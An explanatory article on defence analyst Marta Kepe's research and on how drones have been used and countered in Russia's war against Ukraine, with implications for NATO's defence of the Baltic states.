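# Marta Kepe on the lessons of drone warfare in Russia's war against Ukraine

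## Marta Kepe and her work on the war

Marta Kepe is a senior defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organisation. She writes on European defence, the Russian military, military logistics and how civilians can resist an invader. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she has published two main studies of the war, one on how the Russian army supplied itself and one on how Ukrainian civilians resisted. She mentions drones only in passing and has no known publication devoted to them.

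Before joining RAND in the United States, Kepe worked at RAND Europe, its British arm. She led research there on the military capabilities that European countries would need in future and on how they might buy and maintain equipment together, according to the Atlantic Council's profile, *Marta Kepe*. She has also worked for the Latvian Ministry of Defence and for the NATO Advisory Team in Kosovo. She is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and an adjunct assistant professor at Georgetown University, where she took her master's degree. According to Georgetown's page, also titled *Marta Kepe*, her RAND work supports the US Department of Defense, and she teaches Baltic security at the Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats. She speaks Russian as well as Latvian, English and French, which matters because her study of Russian logistics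 relies mostly on Russian sources.

### Kinds of drone

A drone, or uncrewed aerial system (UAS), is an aircraft without a pilot on board, together with its controls and communications link. Many drones only observe, but others are weapons, whose names overlap in ordinary use. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and cheap, and its operator steers it by onboard camera, usually straight into the target. A loitering munition can circle over an area before it strikes and destroys itself. A one-way attack drone flies to a target, often hundreds of kilometres away, and explodes there. Russia's Shahed-136 is the best-known example. Viktor Taran, head of Ukraine's Kruk training centre for drone operators, puts the Shahed's price at roughly $30,000 to $50,000, against more than $1 million for a Kalibr cruise missile.

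Intermediate-range strike drones, a newer class, hit targets between the front line and those long distances. Ukraine has used them on a large scale against Russian supply convoys since late 2025, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Defenders can use interceptor drones, which are low-cost aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, and electronic warfare, which jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals that drones and other weapons rely on.

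Kepe's writing on drone warfare would fit on a page or two. In June 2018 she and three colleagues discussed cheap drones, swarms and defences against them in a forecast for the European Defence Agency. In 2023 she mentioned drones in three places in her study of Russian logistics. RAND's more substantial publications on the subject have other authors. *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (Black and Kennedy, 2024) covers Russian production, and *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) draws together RAND research for the Pentagon's drone programme. James Black was one of Kepe's co-authors in 2018, but this does not show that she shares his later conclusions.

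### A forecast for European forces

The European Defence Agency helps European Union countries plan and develop military capabilities, mainly through a Capability Development Plan that it revises every few years. For the 2018 revision, it commissioned RAND Europe, supported by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, to consider what European forces might need in 2035 and beyond. In *A Constant Eye on the Future* (Hall, Black and colleagues, 2017), Kepe and her co-authors wrote that the study looked so far ahead because a military capability can take decades to develop and field, while a new threat can appear with little warning.

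Some key findings from a much longer analysis came out in summer 2018 in a short unclassified digest, *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond*, with Kepe as first author (Kepe, Black and colleagues, 2018). She and her colleagues had searched for emerging technologies, written scenarios of future conflicts and, in June 2017, put the problem to military planners and research experts in a tabletop exercise in Brussels. Their list of future requirements came only from that exercise, so it records what officials from the member states, the EU and NATO expected at the time, and the items are not necessarily Kepe's own predictions.

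The team listed autonomous systems among the twelve groups of technology it thought most important, and suggested three uses for them. Swarms of uncrewed vehicles could overwhelm an enemy's defences in the air, on land or at sea. Remotely operated or autonomous medical systems could treat the wounded and bring them out under fire. Uncrewed delivery vehicles could reduce the number of troops needed to protect supply convoys with human drivers. For defence against swarms, the team pointed to directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which can keep firing without using up a small stock of missiles, an advantage soldiers call magazine depth. The team also wanted European forces to be able to disrupt enemy uncrewed vehicles through cyber operations, or take control of them.

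Much of this still seems right after several years of war in Ukraine. Kepe and her co-authors also reported that European forces wanted to avoid "exquisite" platforms, meaning equipment too elaborate for use against simple threats and too expensive to replace when lost, and that they expected to mix costly systems with affordable ones. But the team misjudged who would use cheap drones. It mentioned "fleets of cheap, disposable unmanned air vehicles" as something that non-state groups might improvise from commercial technology, and in the same passage described the major powers as building stealth fighters, advanced tanks and long-range artillery. Six years later, Vladimir Putin was planning a tenfold increase in Russian drone production, to 1.4 million in a single year, according to Black and Kennedy.

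The forecast is out of date as a planning document because the European Defence Agency revised its long-term assessment in 2023 and moved the horizon to 2040 and beyond.

### Russian supply lines in 2022

Protecting supply convoys, one of the uses imagined in 2018, became an urgent problem for Russia in 2022. In *Logistics and Sustainment in the Russian Armed Forces*, Kepe (2023) asked why an army with a large and elaborate supply organisation had so much trouble supplying itself in the first months of the invasion.

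Kepe reviewed dozens of unclassified documents and articles, most of them in Russian and mainly from 2015 to 2022. They included legislation, military journals, encyclopedias and press reports, which she found by searching databases of Russian scholarship and following up references. She had plenty of material on the prewar system, because Russian officers and academics had been complaining about it in print for years, but far less on the war itself. Russia made it a crime in 2022 to discuss many military subjects, and when she finished her analysis in January 2023, no Russian author had published a detailed account of logistics in the invasion. She calls her findings on the fighting preliminary, and they cover only February to May 2022.

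Russia calls military supply, transport and repair "material-technical support". A deputy defence minister runs it through a strict chain of command. In 2020 Russia claimed that about 160,000 military personnel and more than 145,000 civilians worked in it, which it counted as one support person for every five in combat roles. The system mainly uses "push" logistics, in which senior staffs calculate, often months before a war, how much each unit will consume, and supplies go forward at that rate. In a "pull" system, units request what they need. Push logistics suits operations where consumption is steady and easy to estimate. When the enemy does something unexpected, the estimates are wrong and the supplies are in the wrong place.

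Kepe found that Russian writers had identified many of the weak points beforehand. Reformers had abolished the army's motor transport brigades and cut the number of transport battalions, which probably made it harder to move goods by road. Supply brigades had no full-time loading units in peacetime. Corruption was a persistent problem. Exercises between 2017 and 2019 had also shown that the companies that refuel vehicles in the field lacked adequate weapons to repel an attack and could not communicate reliably with their commanders.

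Even so, she blames Russia's failures in 2022 mostly on the invasion plan. Russia's planners seem to have expected very little resistance, so they accepted a great deal of risk on the roads behind their advancing troops. They kept the plan so secret that many combat units had less than 24 hours' notice. They committed nearly all of Russia's major land formations without the mobilisation that Russian doctrine assumes for a large war. This left out the conscripts who staff much of the supply organisation, because they could not legally take part. Russian forces failed to turn Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, into a supply base and never gained control of Ukraine's railways. They did better in the south, at least partly because they could draw on rail links and better supply facilities in occupied Crimea.

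Drones come up in Kepe's study as a threat to Russian supply convoys. A Russian battalion tactical group, the mixed force of infantry, armour and artillery with which Russia fought the early battles, carried two refills of fuel in its own tankers and needed more within four or five days, or sooner in heavy fighting. Russia does not seem to have laid the flexible pipelines that can move fuel over short distances, so tankers had to bring it, sometimes through traffic jams. Kepe writes that Ukrainian infantry, artillery and armed drones made these tankers an early target. She found the lack of protection for convoys surprising, particularly against sensors and drones. Russian manuals describe the dangers to troops on the move in detail, and Russia was itself interested in drones. She again attributes the failure to the planners' false expectations of the war.

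Attacks on the unprotected rear forced some advancing units to halt, or to turn back and secure the road behind them. Lack of fuel may have led crews in the 4th Tank Division to abandon as many as a third of the tanks that its two tank regiments had sent into battle. Kepe adds that this case may be exceptional, because the division's T-80U tanks have gas turbine engines, which burn an unusual amount of fuel.

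Kepe's evidence does not show how much of the damage came from drones. For the attacks on tankers, she cites one news story, from Newsweek in May 2022. She does not count the vehicles that drones destroyed or separate the effect of drones from that of artillery or ambushes. Her account supports only the narrower conclusion that a poorly guarded column of fuel trucks was exposed to several kinds of attack in early 2022, including attack by drones.

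In her conclusion, Kepe discusses what Russian authors were learning from the war. One lesson was that the large-scale use of drones makes fighting units move faster, reduces tactical action overall and forces troops to camouflage themselves better. Supply units then have to become more mobile too. Her source is a September 2022 article by Vladimir Popov about the clothing service's equipment, published in the Russian armed forces' logistics journal. The article is a weak basis for any general view of drone warfare, but it does suggest that the problem had spread quickly, if people responsible for uniforms were already writing about it.

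The most durable part of Kepe's study may be her point about moving ammunition, which did not mention drones. From April 2022, when Russia concentrated on the Donbas region in eastern Ukraine, its forces moved more slowly and fired much more. A single battalion's salvo of 128 large rockets weighs over 38 short tons, or about 35 tonnes. Kepe expected that Russia's need to move such loads, and its reliance on railways to do so, would continue to give an enemy good targets for long-range strikes. The weapons for those strikes reached Ukraine after the period she studied. RSIS now credits drone attacks on convoys behind the front with beginning to shift the initiative towards Ukraine. Convoys are a different target from the railways she had in mind, but the weakness is similar. She was cautious about applying such lessons to other wars, and warned that some features of the war in Ukraine would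 not recur in a conflict that involved NATO more directly.

### Ukrainian civilians

Kepe's other study of the war, *Resisting Russia* (Kepe and Demus, 2023), covers what Ukrainian civilians did during the first four months of the invasion, roughly to the end of June 2022. Kepe and Demus observed that most analysts had concentrated on the fighting between the two armies, although civilian resistance had begun within hours of the invasion. They first reviewed earlier movements of resistance and opposition that had prepared Ukrainian society to mobilise. They then sorted the activities of 2022 using a framework that RAND researchers had developed in 2021 for studying civilian resistance to a foreign occupier, and finished with trends that might appear in future wars.

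Kepe described some of these activities in an interview for HuffPost's *'Ordinary People, Extraordinary Things'*. Some Russian-speaking Ukrainians were trying to build rapport with Russian soldiers so that the soldiers would see them as human beings. Others protested openly in occupied cities such as Kherson. Kepe argued that steady public opposition made it hard for Putin to stage local elections and present the result as popular support, as he had done elsewhere in Ukraine. HuffPost also reported that civilians used harsher methods, such as telling soldiers that they would die in a foreign country or hinting that the food in abandoned houses was poisoned.

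Civilians also helped the army directly, and drones were an important part of that help from the start. According to the journal article *Ukraine's Drone Production*, Ukraine depended heavily early in the war on commercial models such as the DJI Mavic, a small Chinese drone, which citizens donated or buyers found abroad. It had only a limited number of military drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Western supplies were often slow, expensive or insufficient, and export controls and the suppliers' ties with Russia made many Chinese models unavailable or unsafe to rely on. Ukrainians responded by building their own drones, largely through civilian efforts. Gusieva's *Civilian Frontlines* describes how volunteers who took no part in the fighting also raised money for military equipment.

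The evidence on donated and home-built drones comes from these other writers, although the subject is close to that of Kepe and Demus's study. RAND's summary of *Resisting Russia* mentions civilians' contributions to Ukraine's defence only in general terms, which is too little to credit Kepe or Demus with any particular view of what the drones achieved.

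## How Ukraine and Russia use drones and counter them

Kepe wrote about drones in the war mostly as a threat to Russian supply convoys. She did not discuss how Russia used its own drones or how either side jammed or shot down drones. The months she studied came before either army had large numbers of FPV drones.

Most drones carry only a small explosive charge, so they do the most damage to things that can themselves burn or explode, such as ammunition, fuel and parked aircraft. In remarks on other matters, Kepe noted that Russian artillery ammunition lacks the newer propellants and explosives that resist accidental detonation, so stockpiles outside protected positions tended to blow up when attacked. She also reported that the support services of Russia's Aerospace Forces were falling behind in air base security, camouflage and modern aircraft shelters.

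### At the front

*How drones change everything and nothing* (2025), an analysis by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, divides the drone war at the front into three phases. At first both sides used drones mostly to find targets, with models such as the Mavic and Russia's Orlan, a small fixed-wing aircraft. Ukraine lost its larger Bayraktars early on. First-person-view (FPV) drones then became a main weapon, along with heavy multicopters that drop bombs. By 2025 some FPVs were controlled through fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine was building a "Drone Line", a belt of drone units along the front.

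Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, estimates that Ukraine produced about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, a 900-fold increase. It puts use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (2025) estimates 10,000 a day, or about 300,000 a month. These numbers are rough, but the two estimates of use are similar in scale.

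An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can use several against one vehicle, or even one soldier. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes a "kill-zone" that extends 15 to 20 kilometres from the front line, with so many reconnaissance and strike drones that anyone who moves is in danger. Small drones are now the main cause of Russian losses in soldiers and vehicles, according to *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a discussion with the military analyst Rob Lee, attributes 80% of all casualties to drones.

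A share like that counts only the weapon that struck last. RUSI points out that minefields slow Russian troops, while artillery, rockets, cruise missiles and glide bombs force them to spread out. Drones have been killing soldiers already constrained in these ways, and nobody knows how well drones would work alone.

Electronic warfare was the first widespread defense against first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the picture or the controls in the last seconds of flight, when the drone is far from its operator and close to the jammer. Pilots switched to other frequencies, and defenders then jammed those too.

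Russia was the first to field FPVs that avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cable, according to Riley Black (2025) in *Russian Drone Warfare*, a policy brief from Carleton University in Canada. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it that carries both commands and video, so the defender has no radio signal to jam or detect. But the spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives, the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break.

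Automated terminal guidance is another way around jamming. The pilot chooses a target while the link still works, then software on the drone recognises the target in the camera image and steers the last stretch without the pilot. Riley Black judged in November 2025 that AI guidance was still at an early stage. By July 2026, according to RSIS, Ukraine had deployed semi-autonomous drones on a large scale against targets further behind the front.

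Jamming therefore protects troops less well than it used to. *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a RAND study by Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues of what the war implies for American forces, calls electronic warfare a "partial counter" that works against some drones in some circumstances. It recommends large numbers of weapons that physically destroy drones, particularly if enemy drones become more autonomous. Soldiers on both sides also rely on simpler protection, such as nets over roads and metal cages on vehicles.

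Drones cause many of the losses, but they have not helped either army advance quickly. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) attributes this to their small explosive charges. Troops can shelter from a cheap drone in a fortification or even a basement, so neither army can wipe out the other's drone operators across a wide area, and the surviving operators can stop an advance. Hvizda and colleagues add that constant surveillance and loitering munitions have made it much harder to clear mines, which an attacker usually has to do first.

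The balance between the two sides has shifted more than once. Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Russia temporarily closed the gap with Ukraine in 2025 but did not overtake it, and that this partly explained Russia's successes that year. Russia then ran short of pilots. It had planned to recruit many students for its new drone forces but reached only 16% of its target in four months, according to Putiata, another of the newspaper's sources.

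An analyst on RUSI's podcast *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improved position only partly to better drones. He puts more weight on how Ukraine now combines drones with infantry and artillery, while the quality of Russian combat units is declining. If he is right, counting each side's drones is a poor way to predict who will do well.

Neither country makes its drones entirely by itself. Kasapoglu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*, says that Ukraine's production still relies on Chinese components. The Institute for the Study of War says in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* that China helped Russia develop and mass-produce drones that resist jamming. Volunteers matter on both sides. Omelicheva (2026) describes a strike at Chasiv Yar in April 2025 with an Ovod FPV, which volunteers in the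 city of Tula had built with money raised on Telegram. A startup founded the year before had designed the drone's control system.

Russia also uses short-range drones against civilians. UN monitors counted at least 395 people killed and 2,635 injured by such drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The monitors documented operators deliberately attacking people driving private cars, cycling, walking or trying to evacuate. An FPV pilot sees the target on camera until impact, so such attacks are hard to explain as mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War considers the two armies about equally supplied with drones and attributes the difference in harm to civilians to how Russia chooses to use them.

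### Supply lines behind the front

For the first three years of the war, neither side could do much from the air against the roads and depots just behind the other's front line, because air defences were too dense and jamming too effective, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In August 2025, the institute reported that Russia had begun to have some success against these targets, using drones that flew further and faster and resisted jamming better. Such attacks, known as battlefield air interdiction, aim to hit supplies and reinforcements before they can affect a battle. Armies have usually used crewed aircraft for them.

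Ukraine followed in late 2025 with its intermediate-range strike drones, which reach targets roughly 30 to 200 kilometres away. They cost more than FPVs because they need a larger airframe and either a control link that works far behind the front or software that can operate without one. But they threaten targets much more valuable than a single soldier, such as a truck carrying a whole unit's fuel.

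The effects are clearest in the south. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* reports that heavy trucks can no longer cross the Kerch Bridge between Russia and Crimea, and that Ukrainian strikes have put all three ferries on the strait out of service. Russia has to supply the peninsula overland through the occupied territories, where soldiers guard long truck convoys on secondary roads. Private hauliers struggle to insure their vehicles. Fuel is difficult to store in Crimea because any depot may be attacked.

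Crimea helped Russia supply its forces in 2022 but is now hard to supply. Russia is also poorly suited to long road convoys because it relies on railways, which provided 87% of its transport services in 2018, compared with 9% for roads, according to figures Kepe cites.

Russia now guards its convoys, correcting the carelessness that surprised Kepe. But guards offer limited protection, because a defence reaching 200 kilometres back must cover every road in use across ten times the depth of a 20-kilometre kill zone. RSIS expects armies to need new and complex countermeasures that will consume a lot of resources.

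There is good evidence that these drones cause disruption, but RSIS's claim that they have begun to shift the initiative is harder to test. Russia's shortage of drone pilots and Ukraine's better coordination of infantry and artillery date from roughly the same period, and each could explain some of the change.

### Cities, refineries and air bases

One-way attack drones can do much of what cruise missiles do at a small fraction of the price. Epshtein, the head of an American advocacy group, writes in the dispatch *Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* that Russia has launched around 60,000 Shaheds in four years, or about 40 a day. At the prices Taran gives, they would have cost between $1.8 billion and $3 billion. The same money would have bought at most 3,000 Kalibr cruise missiles. A cruise missile still flies faster and carries a bigger warhead, but Hvizda and colleagues expect the difference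 between the two weapons to fade as drones improve.

Russia's strikes come almost every night and often hit power stations and other infrastructure. Since 2022, Kyiv alone has had more than 1,800 air raid alarms totalling over 2,200 hours, or three months, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. One of the largest bombardments of the war killed at least 21 people there on the night before 2 July 2026, Garanich and Harmash (2026) reported for Reuters in *Russia bombards Kyiv in one of war’s biggest strikes*.

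An analyst in RUSI's *Newsnight*, a BBC interview, argued that the raids also serve a purpose whatever they hit, because their number could exhaust Ukraine's air-defence missiles and let the Russian air force operate over the country. He also called the effect of Ukraine's own long-range strikes primarily psychological.

That judgement no longer fits Ukraine's drone attacks in 2026. In March, Ukrainian drones attacked the oil terminal at Primorsk on the Gulf of Finland. On 3 June they struck Kronstadt and hit an oil depot, and smoke was visible over St Petersburg as the city opened its annual economic forum (Albats, 2026, *How Russia Kills and How Ukraine Resists*). Primorsk and Kronstadt are both more than 800 kilometres from Ukraine. *Precise Mass in Action*, a study of the Ukrainian campaign in the RUSI Journal, concludes that current drones can have a strategic impact on the country under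 attack.

Drones of this kind usually navigate by satellite. The defender can jam the satellite signal with noise or send a false one that makes the drone miscalculate its position. Both countries do this widely, according to The Star's *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The drone may then fly off course rather than crash. Russian jamming during the Primorsk attack probably sent one drone into Lithuania, according to Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026).

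Meduza notes that cheap drones also do little damage to concrete and other hardened targets. This is why Russia still uses ballistic missiles, although they are expensive and scarce, and why Ukraine wants its own.

Russia's bombers had no such protection on 1 June 2025. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukrainian agents smuggled small, short-range drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) calls it one of the best-executed covert operations of the war. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but a RAND newsletter published that week said about a dozen bombers had reportedly been destroyed or damaged.

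The figures may differ partly because Ukraine counted every kind of aircraft and any kind of hit, while the lower figure covers only bombers. The lower figure is still the safer guide to what Russia lost, because Ukraine had an obvious interest in a high number. Even a dozen would be a remarkable result for such cheap weapons. The result also supports what Kepe had reported two years earlier about Russia's lack of aircraft shelters and poor base security, although she did not connect either with drones.

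### Shooting down a Shahed

The original Shahed is slow, noisy and propeller-driven, so machine guns mounted on trucks can hit it. Ukraine used these guns alongside missiles. Russia responded by flying the drones above the guns' range, so Ukraine had to use missiles or let the drones pass. Russia also added jet-powered versions, which give gun crews much less time to aim, and decoys, which are cheap drones that produce a strong radar echo. According to the Kyiv Independent, the decoys fill radar screens with false targets and cause the defender to waste ammunition.

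Interceptor drones are Ukraine's main attempt to make the defence affordable again. A pilot on the ground, sometimes with help from software, steers a small, fast drone into the attacking one. In April 2026, Ukraine used an interceptor launched from an uncrewed boat to shoot down a Shahed for the first time, according to Ioanes (2026) in *In first, Ukrainian unmanned vessel launches interceptor to knock out Shahed drone*. Such boats could let Ukraine intercept drones over the sea, before they reach coastal cities. But faster jet-powered drones are also harder for interceptors to catch. Drone technologies stay useful for only a matter of weeks, according to Peterson (2026) in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine’s Drone War*.

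Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* proposes that weapons against drones should cost about as much as the drones, or less. Because some shots miss, an interceptor has to cost less than the drone for the defender to break even. If each shot costs *p* and has a probability *q* of destroying the target, the defender needs 1/*q* shots on average and pays *p*/*q* for each drone destroyed. If a Shahed costs $40,000, the middle of Taran's range, an interceptor that costs the same and hits half the time costs the defender $80,000 per Shahed destroyed. The interceptor would have to cost $20,000 to break even.

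Suppose Russia sends 100 Shaheds, costing $4 million in total, and the defender can fire once at each and again at any that survive. Only the Shahed's price comes from a source. The defender's prices and hit rates are assumptions, with the missile priced at about what Taran gives for a Kalibr.

| | Air-defence missile | Interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price per shot (assumed) | $1 million | $5,000 |
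| Chance of a hit (assumed) | 80% | 50% |
| Shots fired | 120 | 150 |
| Total cost | $120 million | $750,000 |
| Spent per dollar of attack | $30 | $0.19 |
| Shaheds that get through | 4 | 25 |

The interceptor drone has a far better cost exchange than missiles, but it lets 21 more Shaheds through. Stopping those with missiles costs an extra $119 million, or about $5.7 million each. That is too much to spend protecting an empty warehouse, but well worth it for a power station or a block of flats. So it makes sense to keep missiles for the most valuable places, despite their much worse cost exchange, as long as there are enough of them. Decoys make the choice harder. If half the incoming drones were decoys that the defender could not tell from real ones, half of its shots would protect nothing, and Russia would have paid much less for the raid.

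Firing a third interceptor at each of the 25 surviving drones would cost only another $125,000 and would stop about half of them. At these prices, the defender is limited less by money than by the number of interceptors and crews within reach of the drones' route. CEPA warns that building interceptors and training their operators takes time.

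## What NATO and European forces should learn

Kepe gave her most direct advice about drones on 19 September 2024, when she testified by video link to the Standing Committee on National Defence of Canada's House of Commons. Canada leads the NATO force in Latvia, where a Russian Shahed had come down twelve days earlier. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2024), one member asked whether the $46 million of counter-drone equipment that Canada was buying for Latvia could stop Russia's Lancet loitering munitions. Kepe could not say offhand, but she told the committee that the Baltic states needed counter-drone capability "across the spectrum", from very small drones to the Shahed.

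Canada's purchase would meet only part of that need. The equipment was for "class one" drones, NATO's lightest category, which ends at 150 kilograms, while a Shahed weighs about 200.

Kepe also said allied support would be crucial for air defence, and urged governments to make energy, food and water systems more resilient. She called for this resilience while discussing sabotage and cyberattacks, but Russia's drone raids on Ukrainian power stations are another reason for it.

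### Defending the Baltic states

Kepe's February 2024 article *From Forward Presence to Forward Defense* is about NATO's move towards deterrence by denial in the Baltic states. This means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than by threatening the attacker with severe consequences afterwards (deterrence by punishment).

Before 2022, NATO kept a multinational battlegroup in each Baltic state. These units were too small to stop an invasion, but an attack on them would have drawn in the rest of the alliance, which might then have had to win back lost territory. At the Madrid summit in 2022, NATO called Russia its most significant and direct threat and began to strengthen these forces. NATO (2025) sums up the new approach as "repel, don't expel". *Forward Defence in the Cold War* (2025), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that analysts and politicians often call this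 forward defence, though NATO formally does not.

The Baltic states have about 40,000 active-duty troops between them and host about 10,000 from other NATO countries, the Kyiv Independent reports. Germany is setting up a tank brigade in Lithuania, which should be operational by the end of 2027, according to the Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit*. Kepe told the Canadian committee that a continued allied presence would be vital for deterrence and defence.

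Kepe did not connect this policy to drones in her evidence, so the connection made here is an inference. Denial depends on troops who are already near the border when an attack begins. They would need fuel and ammunition immediately, and Kepe's work on Russian convoys describes what can happen to an army that leaves its supply vehicles unprotected. Drones could also help these troops hold their ground, since Ukraine has used drones to stop attacks by a larger army.

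The Dutch research institute Clingendael argued in July 2026 that sensors and drones have made troops near the border easy to find and hit. The deployments that make NATO's promise to defend its members believable may therefore not survive the opening attack, and both sides have more reason to strike first. Clingendael recommends adding dispersed forces that are hard to detect, while keeping a credible presence in the region.

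The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a plan for NATO's eastern border, similarly combines uncrewed systems with soldiers. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, it includes a large zone of uncrewed systems, a permanent sensor network and munitions stocked in advance. It also keeps combat-ready brigades in the region, so the uncrewed systems would add to the soldiers without replacing them.

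### How far to copy Ukraine

Most analysts agree that NATO needs more drones and better defences against them, but they disagree about how much of Ukraine's way of fighting the alliance should copy.

Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), writing for LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, focus more on the "ecosystem" that produces Ukraine's drones than on the drones themselves. In that system, operators tell manufacturers what has stopped working, and the manufacturers change the next batch. If a NATO country bought only the drones, Russian jammers might defeat them within weeks, so it would also need to learn how to keep changing them. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill propose that NATO countries offer Ukraine binding defence contracts in return for its expertise. They add that NATO countries cannot learn these lessons if they concede Russia's strategic goals.

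Latvia and Britain lead an international coalition that supplies Ukraine with drones, which gives Latvian officials and companies regular contact with the people who use them. *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) also argues that European countries will need Kyiv's help to prepare for drone attacks.

RUSI's 2025 commentary against replacing traditional firepower argues that drones are useful but cannot substitute for artillery and air power. It notes that Ukraine's drones depend greatly on minefields and heavier weapons, and that Russia has had years to adapt to the drones. A NATO army built around small drones would be attacking Russia in the way Russian troops are best prepared to resist.

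Stacie Pettyjohn, an American defence analyst, gave The Cipher Brief practical reasons for similar caution. The radios on cheap drones interfere with one another, which limits how many can attack together. Better radios would solve this but cost more. Operators also need a lot of training. Small drones therefore cannot match the volume of fire of other weapons, although Pettyjohn agrees that they have transformed close combat.

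Hvizda and colleagues at RAND want American forces to have large numbers of drones and counter-drone weapons, but expect them to rely on air superiority too. Air superiority means enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive enemy interference. With it, aircraft can destroy the depots and launch sites behind a drone attack, leaving fewer drones for troops to shoot down. Osburg and colleagues argue that large numbers of drones could help the United States defeat an opponent with larger forces. These drones would cost orders of magnitude less than today's military equipment, yet be good enough for their part of a mission.

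RUSI and Hvizda and colleagues agree more than their different emphases suggest, because both count on air power. They disagree with the LSE study mainly about whether NATO can expect to fight a different kind of war from Ukraine's.

### Drones over Poland and the Baltic states

NATO has already dealt with drones over its own territory. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament that the authorities had recorded 19 incursions and that pilots had shot down three drones, probably four. According to RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, two Dutch F-35 fighters shot down several of the drones, which were Gerans (the Russian version of the Shahed) or Gerberas (cheap decoys).

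Tusk said that the pilots had fired at the drones that posed a direct threat, so four out of 19 is a poor measure of NATO's ability to hit drones. But the incident showed the disadvantages of using fighters. Each shot used up an expensive missile, possibly on a decoy. Missiles can also endanger people on the ground. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, rather than a drone, had wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki that night.

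Two days later, NATO announced Operation Eastern Sentry, which reinforced its air defences along the eastern border. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that Poland and Romania were deploying Merops, an American system that uses small interceptor drones.

In 2026 the Baltic states also had to deal with Ukrainian drones that had gone off course. One entered Lithuania in March during the attack on Primorsk and is not known to have been shot down. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO mission shot down another over southern Estonia. The drone had arrived from Russian airspace, according to Vukovic (2026) in *Rat skrivenih frekvencija i bumerang prema Baltiku*, an article on a Croatian news site.

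Vukovic suggests that Russia may be deliberately using jamming to turn Ukraine's drones into a problem for Ukraine's allies. In 2024, Kepe offered the Canadian committee a simpler explanation for some of the jamming, saying that recent interference with satellite navigation in the Baltic region might come from Russia strengthening drone defences around its western cities. If so, Russia could unintentionally send Ukrainian drones into Estonia or Lithuania by protecting St Petersburg and its oil terminals. The diverted drones are consistent with both explanations.

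Russia's intentions with its own drones are also difficult to prove. Zvenyhorodskyi regards the incursions as tests of Europe's defences. Kepe was more cautious about the Shahed in Latvia, saying that no one really thought Russia had sent it there on purpose, that it might have malfunctioned on its way to Ukraine, and that she would wait for the investigation. But she said Russia could still learn from how the Baltic states and NATO reacted.

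The Polish case is harder to explain as a malfunction because so many drones crossed in one night, although Ukrainian jamming could push several off course at once.

The defender has to detect the drone whether Russia or Ukraine sent it, and may have only minutes to decide whether to shoot. The political response should depend on which country sent it. Ukraine can change its flight routes or warn its neighbours before an attack, and has strong reasons to do so. NATO has to assume that Russia may repeat anything it does without consequences.

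### Whether NATO would control the air

On paper, NATO has a large advantage over Russia. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, calculated in 2024 that NATO had ten times as many military aircraft as Russia and more than three times as many active-duty ground troops. It also expected NATO's aircraft to be better. If most of them took part in a war, Russia would struggle to keep its air force flying near the front.

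But these totals include the United States. Harvard's Belfer Center advises European governments to plan for a war in the Baltic region in which American help is reduced, late or inconsistent. European air forces would still have many modern fighters, but they rely on the United States for much of the intelligence, electronic warfare and aerial refuelling needed for a campaign against air defences.

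Russia's air defences are another obstacle. Kepe described those in Kaliningrad and around St Petersburg as capable and dense. Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, also has coastal defence missiles that can reach into neighbouring countries. NATO aircraft would have to destroy or avoid these defences before they could steadily support troops in the Baltic states. Meanwhile, Russia might try to seize a small area quickly and leave NATO to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. Deterrence by denial aims to prevent such a seizure, so air superiority in the third week might come too late.

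Ukraine's recent experience suggests that drones could speed up this campaign. CEPA reported in June 2026 that Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian air defences, which began in summer 2025, had left large parts of occupied Ukraine almost undefended against air attack. Ukraine did this with a much smaller air force than Europe's. Crewed aircraft might still be unsafe over those areas, because a few surviving missile launchers can threaten them. But NATO could use cheap drones to find and exhaust Russian air defences before risking its fighters.

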